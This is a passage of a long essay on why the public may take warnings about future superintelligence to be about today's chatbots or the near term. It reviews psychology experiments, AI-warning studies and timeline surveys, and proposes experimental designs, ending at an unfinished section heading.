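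In attribute substitution, a person answers a difficult question by answering an easier one instead. "What could a future superintelligence do?" is very difficult, because nobody has seen one and experts disagree. "Does the chatbot I use seem dangerous?" is much easier. A listener whose chatbot apologises whenever it gets a recipe wrong will answer no to the easier question, and so think a researcher's warning about superintelligence is silly. Her brother, whose chatbot said something creepy last night, thinks the researcher is obviously right. Attribute substitution can therefore make a warning more or less convincing, depending on how the familiar product behaves.

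Reasoning from today's products to future systems isn't always a mistake. Barnett and colleagues do it deliberately when they argue that the friendliness of language models counts against Soares and Yudkowsky's theory, and they defend the inference. In attribute substitution, the listener skips the inference. One sign of this would be that she can't explain why her chatbot's behaviour should be evidence about a superintelligence.

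A well-known study shows how to test whether people judge future AI by the chatbot they use now. In 1988, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be perfect) when the dating question came first, as if students had used their love lives to judge their whole lives. Later research has found that question order usually matters much less, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to what would happen with AI. But the same design would work. Researchers could ask half the participants about their chatbot before asking them about superintelligence, and ask the other half in the reverse order.

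The chatbot comes to mind first partly because it is familiar. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman described the availability heuristic, judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have K as their third letter than begin with it, but people tend to think the reverse because it is easier to think of "kitchen" than of "acknowledge". In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman later used accessibility, the ease with which thoughts come to mind, to help explain attribute substitution. People tend to substitute whatever comes to mind most easily.

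Availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, can affect both what listeners think a researcher said and what they believe about it. Listeners who think first of a chatbot may take "AI" to mean chatbots, and may later treat chatbots as evidence about superintelligence. Someone who has never used a chatbot might think first of a killer robot from a film, in which case availability would not lead them to hear the warning as a claim about today's products.

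The availability heuristic explains the near-term reading less well. No one can recall an AI killing everyone, so on its own the heuristic should make the catastrophe feel unlikely. It would make the danger feel more pressing only if the listener could recall something alarming, such as a recent news story about an AI that broke into a company's computers.

### Vivid stories and distant dates

The last explanation comes from Trope and Liberman (2010), who argue in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* that people think more abstractly about things that are further from their direct experience. The distance can be in time, space, social relationship (a stranger is more distant than a friend) or likelihood (an improbable event is more distant than a probable one). For example, a guest thinks of a wedding next year as a celebration of love, but the day before it, they think about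 what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

On this theory, a distant AI catastrophe should normally seem abstract, something like "humanity loses control". The idea that vivid warnings cause the near-term reading depends on the reverse effect. If the researcher describes the lights going out and the phones going dead, the detail might make the event feel close, because people usually picture only near events in such detail. Trope and Liberman hold that the influence runs both ways, and *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reports four studies that support the reverse effect. Participants who thought about why someone would do an activity, the more abstract way to think about it, considered a more distant time suitable for it than participants who thought about how to do it.

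Choosing a suitable time for an activity is quite different from estimating when a disaster will happen. Even if vividness does make the disaster seem closer, it only changes how the listener feels about the date. A listener could correctly report that the researcher said "perhaps in forty years" and still be too worried to sleep.

The theory also has a serious replication problem. Hundreds of published experiments test its predictions. *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan, Kochersberger and colleagues, 2015) combined many of them and found a medium-sized average effect, but such an average can be too high if researchers mostly publish the experiments that worked. The largest direct test so far, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), involved 78 laboratories and 11,775 people in 27 countries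 and regions.

Participants chose between an abstract and a concrete description of everyday actions such as locking a door, which could be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". In the experiment on time, half the participants imagined doing these things tomorrow and half imagined doing them next year. As the theory predicts, people who imagined next year chose the abstract description slightly more often, an average of 9.41 times out of 19, against 9.09 for those who imagined tomorrow.

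Psychologists often express such a difference in standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores vary. The original 1998 experiment found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, but Calderon and colleagues found 0.08. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the typical earlier experiment had 70.

The evidence was no better for the other three kinds of distance. Calderon and colleagues found no clear effect of distance in space or of likelihood. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, apparently because the abstract descriptions also sound nicer and people prefer to describe someone like themselves favorably. The likelihood result is nearly as relevant to warnings about AI as the one about time, since many listeners think an AI catastrophe is improbable as well as far in the future.

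Defenders of the theory say the replication was flawed. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the journal that published the replication, objects that many participants weren't paying attention, that some weren't native speakers of the study's language, and that translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues had already checked whether inattention affected their results. When they excluded the fifth of participants in the time experiment who couldn't remember which date they had imagined, the estimate stayed at 0.08. This suggests that careless participants weren't hiding a large effect, though it doesn't address the complaint about translations.

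The theory has also done badly in tests that don't depend on this questionnaire. For *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 conference talk, researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data from 2015 with a correction for unpublished results and estimated that distance had almost no effect on abstraction. That estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, which is critical of the theory, warns that the method can shrink a real effect towards zero. In 2022 the blog's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* had predicted that the multi-laboratory project would find a negligible effect.

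This research mostly concerns whether distance makes people think abstractly. The explanation for the near-term reading depends on the reverse, that vivid detail makes an event feel closer, which Calderon and colleagues didn't test. Their result weakens the theory behind this explanation but doesn't refute it. The most relevant practical experience comes from climate campaigners, who have often tried to make climate change feel closer in the hope that people would act. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* (2025) finds little evidence that this works on its own, although a person could feel that a danger is close and still do nothing about it.

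Construal level theory is the weakest of these explanations. It may also be unnecessary, because a vivid story is easy to recall, and ease of recall alone could make the catastrophe seem more likely (the availability heuristic).

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes the warning or what participants see before it. To test them, the experimenter would have to ask participants separately what the speaker claimed and what they themselves now believe.

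| Explanation | What to change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational relevance | Add "though perhaps not for decades" | Fewer people report that the speaker meant soon, but they may still think he meant a chatbot |
| Reference of "AI" | Replace "AI" with "a machine far smarter than people, which nobody has built" | Fewer people report that he meant a chatbot, but they may still think he meant soon |
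| Attribute substitution | Ask about people's own chatbot before asking about the future system | People repeat the warning correctly, but their two answers become more alike |
| Availability | Show people news about another kind of AI first, such as military drones | More people picture a drone, and judge the warning by it |
| Construal level theory | Give the same date in a vivid story and in a plain statement | People remember the date correctly, but it feels nearer after the story |

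The results might not separate the explanations this clearly, because people who take a warning to be about today's products tend to assume it is about the near term too. Naming the right system could therefore also correct the date they have in mind, even if the speaker said nothing about time. If people who hear the vivid story only rate the catastrophe as more likely, availability would be enough to explain the result, so the experimenter would also have to ask how far away the catastrophe feels.

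The best way to give a warning about future AI depends on whether listeners are misunderstanding it or misjudging it. If most of them misunderstand, a few extra words saying which system is meant and when it is expected should help a great deal. Those words will change very little for listeners who understand the warning but judge superintelligence by their chatbots, because they would need a reason to think that the chatbot is a poor guide.

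## Experiments on time frames, wording and AI warnings

Psychologists have long tested how people respond to a warning's wording and the period it covers. Most of their experiments concern ordinary hazards such as car crashes, floods and rain. Since 2024 several research teams have run similar experiments with forecasts and warnings about AI, but these mostly measure what people believe after reading a text rather than what they think the author meant.

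### One trip or a lifetime

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most people knew that belts worked. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. About one trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury, and a risk that small is easy to ignore. But someone who travels by car for fifty years makes about 40,000 trips, and the chance of at least one disabling injury over all of them is

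1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.33

or one in three. The same calculation gives about a 1% chance of death.

The three psychologists tried both versions on 79 people in Oregon, mostly students. Of those who read the risk for a single trip, 10% expected to change their seat-belt use. Of those who read the risk for 40,000 trips, or a lifetime of driving, 39% expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the first group and 78% in the second.

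The time frame may not explain the whole difference, because the single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, ran a larger test with 285 people in eight groups. Some saw or heard an announcer tell drivers that one in three of them would be seriously injured. Of those who got one version of this message, 11% to 24% later reported wearing belts more often, depending on the version. So did 31% of a group who got both the television and radio versions, and 6% of those who got no message. But 14% of a group who watched a film about drunk driving that didn't mention seat belts also reported wearing them more. With about 35 people in each group, that 14% was only five people, so the experiment can't show how much of the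 change came from the lifetime figure and how much from simply thinking about crashes.

Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect with flooding in Switzerland. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (2006), they reported that people saw more danger when they read the chance of a flood over several decades than when they read the chance for one year. Both figures can describe the same risk, since a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years.

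A shorter period can also make a hazard more alarming. In *When a Day Means More than a Year* (2004), Sucharita Chandran and Geeta Menon compared health messages about something that happens to people "every day" with messages that said "every year". "Every day" made the hazard feel closer and more concrete, and made people think they were more at risk. This is compatible with the seat-belt and flood results, because a longer period raises the probability in those messages, whereas "every day" makes the hazard sound frequent and near.

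Someone giving a warning about AI also has to choose a time frame. The forecaster in the first invented example above put the risk of catastrophe at 4% by 2030 and 16% by 2050. A campaigner could quote the 16% and a lobbyist the 4%, and both would be reporting her accurately. The experiments suggest that 16% would alarm people more, but 2050 might also feel too far away to matter. Because the experiments were about floods and seat belts, they don't show which effect would be stronger for AI.

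Driving also differs from superintelligence in how the risk is spread over time. A driver takes roughly the same small risk thousands of times, so compounding it gives a sensible lifetime figure. The risk from AI may be almost nothing for years and then rise steeply when a certain system arrives. Applying the seat-belt formula to a 10% risk for next year gives 96% over the next 30 years, which is almost certainly not what the person who gave the 10% believes.

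Slovic and colleagues also gave a reason why describing a worse catastrophe may not help. They quoted a review of earlier research suggesting that people may find a very severe consequence less likely. For example, someone may believe that neglecting her teeth will lead to cavities but not that it will lead to blindness. If AI warnings work the same way, listeners could find "everyone will die" less believable than a smaller disaster, even if they understand exactly which system the speaker means.

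### Thirty per cent of what?

A percentage can also be ambiguous. For "A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow" (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked passers-by in five cities what that phrase meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about 30% of days with a forecast like tomorrow's. New York was the only city where most people chose this meaning. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, more people thought it would rain for 30% of the day than chose it, and others thought it would rain over 30% of the area.

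New Yorkers may have done better because they had long been used to such forecasts, which the mass media in Athens and Milan rarely gave. Someone who hears "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone" is more like the people in Athens and Milan, and may not know whether the 20% is a conditional risk or the risk by some date. Gigerenzer recommended that weather forecasters say what the percentage refers to, and that would help here too, for example "if someone builds a superintelligence this century, I think there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone".

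Many warnings avoid numbers and say what AI "can" or "could" do. *Can > Will* (2013), by Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková, found that when people are shown a range of possible outcomes and asked what *can* happen, they tend to pick one at the extreme end, which may be very unlikely. But people who read that something can happen tend to think it is fairly probable. Teigen, Filkuková and Sigrid Hohle found the same pattern with climate forecasts in *It can become 5 °C warmer* (2018). Their participants used "can" for warming near the top of the range, and readers gave those outcomes a higher probability than the forecasts did.

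Listeners could misread a date in the same way. The second invented forecast above gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026 and had a median of 2030. That forecaster could truthfully say that AGI "could arrive as early as 2026", meaning that 2026 is about the earliest date she thinks possible. A listener who hears "could" as "probably will" will think she predicted AGI for 2026, and if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2027, he will think she was wrong. He should be able to tell from "as early as" that she has named an extreme, but a headline writer can easily drop those words.

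This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about quantities such as degrees of warming, but it suggests giving the median along with the earliest date as a precaution. Saying "It could come as early as 2026, but I think it's as likely as not to take until 2030" makes the mistake much less likely.

### A forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how people respond when a forecast about AI gives a definite year. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups (article in The Journal of Politics; abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth read no forecast. Here "transformative AI" meant AI that could replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, which is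 a much lower bar than AI that could take over the world.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. They rated how worried they were about job loss and said whether they supported retraining schemes, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone).

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, people who read a forecast for 2026 were not significantly more worried than people who read one for 2060, and the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when people expected job losses. Taken together, the three forecast groups were modestly more concerned about unemployment from technology than people who had read no forecast, but they wanted much the same policies. An earlier paper by Zhang, *No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences* (2022), came to a similar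 conclusion about policy.

*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news story from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that only the forecast for 2060, of the three tested, significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, because a nurse who read in March 2024 that AI could replace her by 2026 had good reason to doubt it. But the experiment did not test how credible people found each forecast.

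The different results for the three forecasts could also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. If all three forecasts raised worry by less than that, which of them reached statistical significance could be a matter of luck. Combining the groups would make the small effect easier to detect, as happened here. A significant result for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 do not by themselves show that the later date worried people more.

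The university's own news story is not quite consistent with the abstract, either. It says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, whereas the abstract says that they generally did not increase concern. The forecasts were about jobs, but a caption refers to "a shorter AI-takeover timeline".

In the experiment, Menon and Zhang found no sign that a distant date made people less worried than a near one. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who thinks a dangerous system is probably decades away and fears that people will stop listening if a warning mentions 2060. It is uncertain whether the same is true of warnings about extinction. Many participants could expect to be retired by 2060, so job losses then would not threaten them much, whereas extinction would still kill anyone alive.

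The results are less informative about the near-term reading because they measure what participants believed. A person can remember "2060" and still expect AI to take her job in five years. The texts also described the rapid progress of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who read them predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, which may mean that the descriptions of progress influenced them more than the year did. If so, a speaker could lead listeners to expect automation sooner simply by explaining why she is worried about AI.

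### Making a danger feel close

People can read that something will happen in a given year without imagining it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried a much more vivid method. Participants told an AI system about their lives and then wrote a story with it about how some event would affect them. In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people, the story began with a 14-month wait for an appointment with a specialist, because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In another experiment, with 894 people, the story was about hackers attacking the satellites that everyday life depends on.

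The researchers compared these participants with people who read an expert-written story on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Subject | What changed | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | How close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
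| Science funding | Support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | How close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more for satellites than for science funding. One possible reason is that people had firmer views on science funding. Among participants who knew little about it, the personal story increased support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it had almost no effect on the other participants. The researchers also measured attitudes with seven questions in the second experiment instead of two, which may explain part of the difference.

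These effects are large compared with the 0.08 that Calderon and colleagues found when they tested construal level theory, and they are more relevant to whether vivid warnings make a danger feel near. But "close" in *The As-If Machine* meant close to the participant's own life, and people didn't have to say when they thought the event would happen. A person may feel that a satellite attack would affect her badly and still think it is twenty years off. The writing exercise also took about six minutes and used details of each person's circumstances, which a book or news report about AI can't do for all its readers.

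In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned people who work in AI to read one of four texts. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose because it presents a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. The others were Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mainly about other technologies, and a Wired article that doesn't mention AGI or extinction.

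Field found no significant differences in how the texts changed people's views. He suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text can't easily shift, and he may be right. But only 87 of his 111 participants continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. An experiment that small will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, which is more than twice the effect of a personal story on closeness.

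### What people believe after an alarming text

The largest set of AI experiments tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics say. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was half American and half British. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about extinction, all about present harms or all about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets would differ in content but not style.

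The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they even increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was 0.12 points, which was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction some results would probably have appeared significant by chance.

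One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment had more participants and found a small, non-significant change in the opposite direction, so the earlier result was probably a fluke. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals. It adds that extinction talk could still affect what governments regulate and which research gets funding, and that showing headlines to individuals can't test this.

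People in every group were more worried about present harms than about extinction. This doesn't establish that they understood the warnings and thought them exaggerated, because Hoes and Gilardi measured likelihood by asking whether outcomes would happen "within the next ten years". Someone who expects a superintelligence in 2050 and is terrified of it should give extinction a low score on that question, and so should someone who thinks only of ChatGPT and finds it harmless. The scores don't distinguish these two people, although the first agrees with those giving the warning and the second has misunderstood them.

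The choice of words may matter less than critics of AI journalism tend to assume. Many object to describing AI as if it were human because they think it misleads readers about what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people several pages about either large language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Each text came in two versions. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

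The researchers measured 13 opinions before and after the reading, including whether humans might lose control of AI. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, 12 of the 13 comparisons favoured the hypothesis that human-like language made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. The study used neutral texts in a single session, so it doesn't rule out an effect from years of headlines. The results suggest that replacing "thinks" with "computes" in a warning will not do much to correct a listener who has the wrong system in mind.

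A further 97 people in the same study read excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed, which is odd because such warnings are usually about that danger. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, which may have hidden a change. Or the packet may have worsened people's general opinion of AI without persuading them that humans would lose control of it.

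The study compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so the change could come partly from taking the same kind of survey twice. The packet also gave a rough time frame. One excerpt warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", and the next sentence mentioned a ticking clock, so a reader who concluded that the danger was near would have understood the passage correctly.

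The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem for a survey at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university and raised objections. The audience answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

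The change in the median exaggerates the shift in opinion. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 61% gave the same answer each time. The survey offered seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so the median jumped a full step when enough people moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which gives a better idea of how much the audience changed its mind.

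The event had the most effect on people new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. But everyone had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and some may have given higher figures because they had just listened to its author. Without a similar group who heard a different talk, nobody can say how much of the rise was due to his arguments.

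Kestin and Soares worded their question more carefully than most. They asked about "future AI advances", which ruled out the chatbots of the day, and told people to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded. But they gave no date, so one person who answered 70% might have been thinking of the next five years and another of the next five centuries.

### Asking listeners what they heard

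The results of these AI experiments cover people's beliefs, worries and policy preferences. They don't include which system people thought the warning was about or when they thought its author expected the danger, so they don't show whether people took it as a warning about current products or the near future.

When Field asked his experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one chose the assumption that people who warn about it are "talking exclusively about LLMs". Another replied that current LLMs lack reasoning abilities and have no motivations of their own. A follow-up question would have shown whether the second expert had a good argument that LLMs will never become dangerous or was making the assumption that the first complained about.

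A survey experiment with 2,000 participants is a partial precedent. It measured which applications people think use "AI", and some of its results are in *Appendix C* on the website of a research group on AI governance. Researchers could similarly test which applications people think a warning about AI refers to.

A direct test could use four short messages from the same speaker, with each participant reading one at random:

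| | No date | An uncertain date |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | AI could kill everyone. | AI could kill everyone. I don't know when. It might be two years from now or forty. |
| A future system | A machine far smarter than any human could kill everyone. Nobody has built one yet. | A machine far smarter than any human could kill everyone. Nobody has built one yet, and I don't know when anyone will. It might be two years from now or forty. |

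The message should disappear before the questions begin. Participants would first write, in their own words, what kind of AI the speaker meant and when the speaker thought the danger would come. Multiple-choice questions should come later, because a list that includes "a future superintelligence" would suggest an idea people might not have had. Two assistants who don't know which message each person read would sort the written answers. For messages without a date, they should count "the speaker didn't say" as the correct answer about timing. A third question, on why the speaker gave the warning, would show whether participants took it as marketing. Participants should say what they themselves believe, about both the chatbots they use and a future superintelligence, only after answering these questions.

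The researchers would also have to keep participants who misunderstand the text. Experimenters often give a comprehension test and exclude anyone who does badly, as Hou and colleagues did with 85 of their 900 participants. That makes sense when the aim is to measure how a text affects people who have read it properly, but here it could remove the people the experiment is about.

The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 40% of people who read "AI could kill everyone" think the speaker means a current product, and naming the future system lowers that to 30%. The experiment would need about 720 people, half reading each wording, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The same people could be used to test whether adding a date makes readers less likely to hear a near-term claim, and whether naming the system changes the date they report.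 Testing whether the two additions work better together than separately would take about four times as many people.

A fifth group should read a warning that is about the next year, such as Christiano's. Most of them ought to answer "within a year". If they answer "decades", listeners are making the opposite mistake with some of the warnings of 2026, and other speakers' use of a phrase such as "perhaps not for decades" could make it worse.

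The test should also include what people see in practice. Some participants could read a full interview while others read only its headline, which would show how much of the near-term reading comes from editors' headlines. The researchers should ask everyone again a week later, because people may remember that a scientist said AI could kill everyone long after forgetting that he said he didn't know when.

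## Surveys of when the public and experts expect powerful AI

Pollsters have asked thousands of people when they expect powerful AI, and the answers give some evidence of what listeners believe before they hear a warning. Those beliefs matter because someone who thinks AGI already exists will take a warning about AGI to be about the present, even if she hears every word correctly, while someone who thinks it will never exist may understand the warning and ignore it. The polls can't show how anyone understood a particular warning, because respondents weren't reacting to one.

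### Do people think AGI is already here?

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked Americans when several kinds of AI would arrive. The median answers in its *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* were two years for AGI and five years for both "human-level AI" and superintelligence. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* notes that these medians leave out everyone who answered "never".

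The researchers didn't define "AGI" or "human-level AI". Many specialists use the terms almost interchangeably, but respondents expected AGI three years earlier than human-level AI. The Institute takes this to mean that the public expects AI to become general before it reaches human level. ChatGPT was already general if the word only means being able to talk about anything. Some respondents were probably also guessing what an unfamiliar term meant.

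The website BroBible reported that 30% of survey respondents believed AGI already existed. It described AGI as AI that can perform any task a human can, but respondents did not see such a definition, so the figure doesn't show how many believed that AI this capable existed. The figure is also second-hand and three years old. If it is roughly right, nearly a third of Americans could have heard a 2023 warning about AGI as a warning about something they could already use.

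*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 63% of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Policy results like this are hard to interpret because some supporters may have wanted to ban the next ChatGPT rather than a distant technology.

Two American polls from 2025 found very different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of 2,000 adults expected "expert-level AI" within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. In a poll by Public First (2025), just over 21% expected AGI before the end of the decade.

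The first poll did give respondents definitions, but also some encouragement to expect rapid progress. Respondents read that several companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks, according to the text reproduced in the polling firm's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). This may have led them to give earlier dates, although few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. They could also answer "already exists", and it is unclear from the Future of Life Institute's summary whether its 49% includes the people who did.

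People can worry about AI without having any date in mind. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The question concerned AI already in use. People who dislike today's AI products may connect a warning about superintelligence with those products, whenever they expect superintelligence to arrive.

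### Most Swedes say never

The best evidence on people who expect no such system comes from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October 2024, about a quarter of those they had invited at random. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and people who said yes then chose the period in which they expected it. The table shows three of the six developments, with some periods combined and results given as percentages of everyone who answered.

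| Development | Within 5 years | 6–10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 22 | 35 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 72 |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 3 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 66 |

Fors Connolly and colleagues treat the second item as AGI. They write in their abstract that people expected it "beyond 20 years", which doesn't fit their own figures. The middle answer was 11 to 15 years among those who expected it at all, and "never" among all respondents.

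More people expected an uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job. These expectations don't strictly conflict, since a machine could outwit governments and still be unable to do a plumber's job. But they suggest that people, unlike most researchers, didn't see human-level AI as a step towards superintelligence.

These results don't show that people rarely take warnings to be about the near term, because someone who answered "never" could still hear a warning as an absurd claim about the next few years.

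The researchers had thought that people who knew more about AI might give different dates. They asked respondents to rate their own knowledge on a four-point scale, but the ratings had almost no relationship to the dates. Among people who gave a date, the correlation was 0.02 for AGI and 0.14 for superintelligence. People who claimed more knowledge expected superintelligence slightly later, though this accounts for only about 2% of the variation in dates. Education and gender had no significant relationship with the dates. Older people expected superintelligence somewhat sooner.

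Fors Connolly and colleagues describe this as a link between expertise and more cautious forecasts, but that is too strong, because they didn't test anyone's knowledge. Bryson Gillette did, with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Of the Americans with high scores, 77% thought that superhuman AI would be developed, against 54% of those with low scores. The pattern reversed for self-rated knowledge, with 59% of people who called their knowledge advanced or expert expecting superhuman AI, against 70% of those who claimed only a basic understanding. On the same test, just under half of adults correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, so some listeners may mistake a true statement about today's systems for a prediction.

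### How the question changes the answer

Forecasters usually give their timelines by estimating either the chance that a technology will exist by a given year, such as 2034, or the year by which that chance reaches a given level, such as 50%. Someone who had already assigned a probability to every year could answer both questions from the same curve. Most people have never done this, and their answers may imply different curves depending on which question they get.

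Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both kinds in May 2024, with 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. They asked about AI that can perceive and feel things from its own point of view, which is a different milestone from AGI, but the method would work for either. Each person answered one kind of question. These are the median answers:

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
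|---|---|---|
| Chance that it exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

When asked how likely such AI is by 2100, the public said 60%. When asked for the year by which it is 90% likely, the public said 2075. These answers conflict partly because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". Elsewhere in the survey, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have such experiences. Someone who believes that can't give a probability above 75% for any year, but the survey still required her to name a year for 90%.

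The mismatch is mostly at the later dates. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the median dates, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of question. Their survey is therefore poor evidence that either form makes people expect the system sooner overall, though it does suggest that a single survey figure can mislead. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of average. The public's median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the mean was 2179 because some people gave extremely distant years.

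Leaving out the sceptics can matter more than the form of the question. In 2023, according to Anthis and colleagues, the median American forecast for sentient AI was five years away, or about 2028, but that figure also excludes people who said "never". A year later the public's median for something very similar was 2050, and expectations probably didn't shift by 22 years in that time.

Even experts' answers can shift by decades when the milestone changes. Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at all *tasks*, and do so more cheaply, by 2047, but a 50% chance that all *occupations* would be fully automatable only by 2116.

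An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts is therefore hard to justify. Perhaps "all tasks" made respondents think of a list of tests, and "all occupations" made them think of a surgeon or a priest. The forecasts are old and are weak evidence of what the same researchers would answer today. Still, they show that a listener who gives one date for "AGI" and another for "AI that can do my job" is being inconsistent in much the same way as people who study AI for a living. The Swedish question was about jobs, which may partly explain why so many people answered "never".

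### What experts and AI company staff expect in 2026

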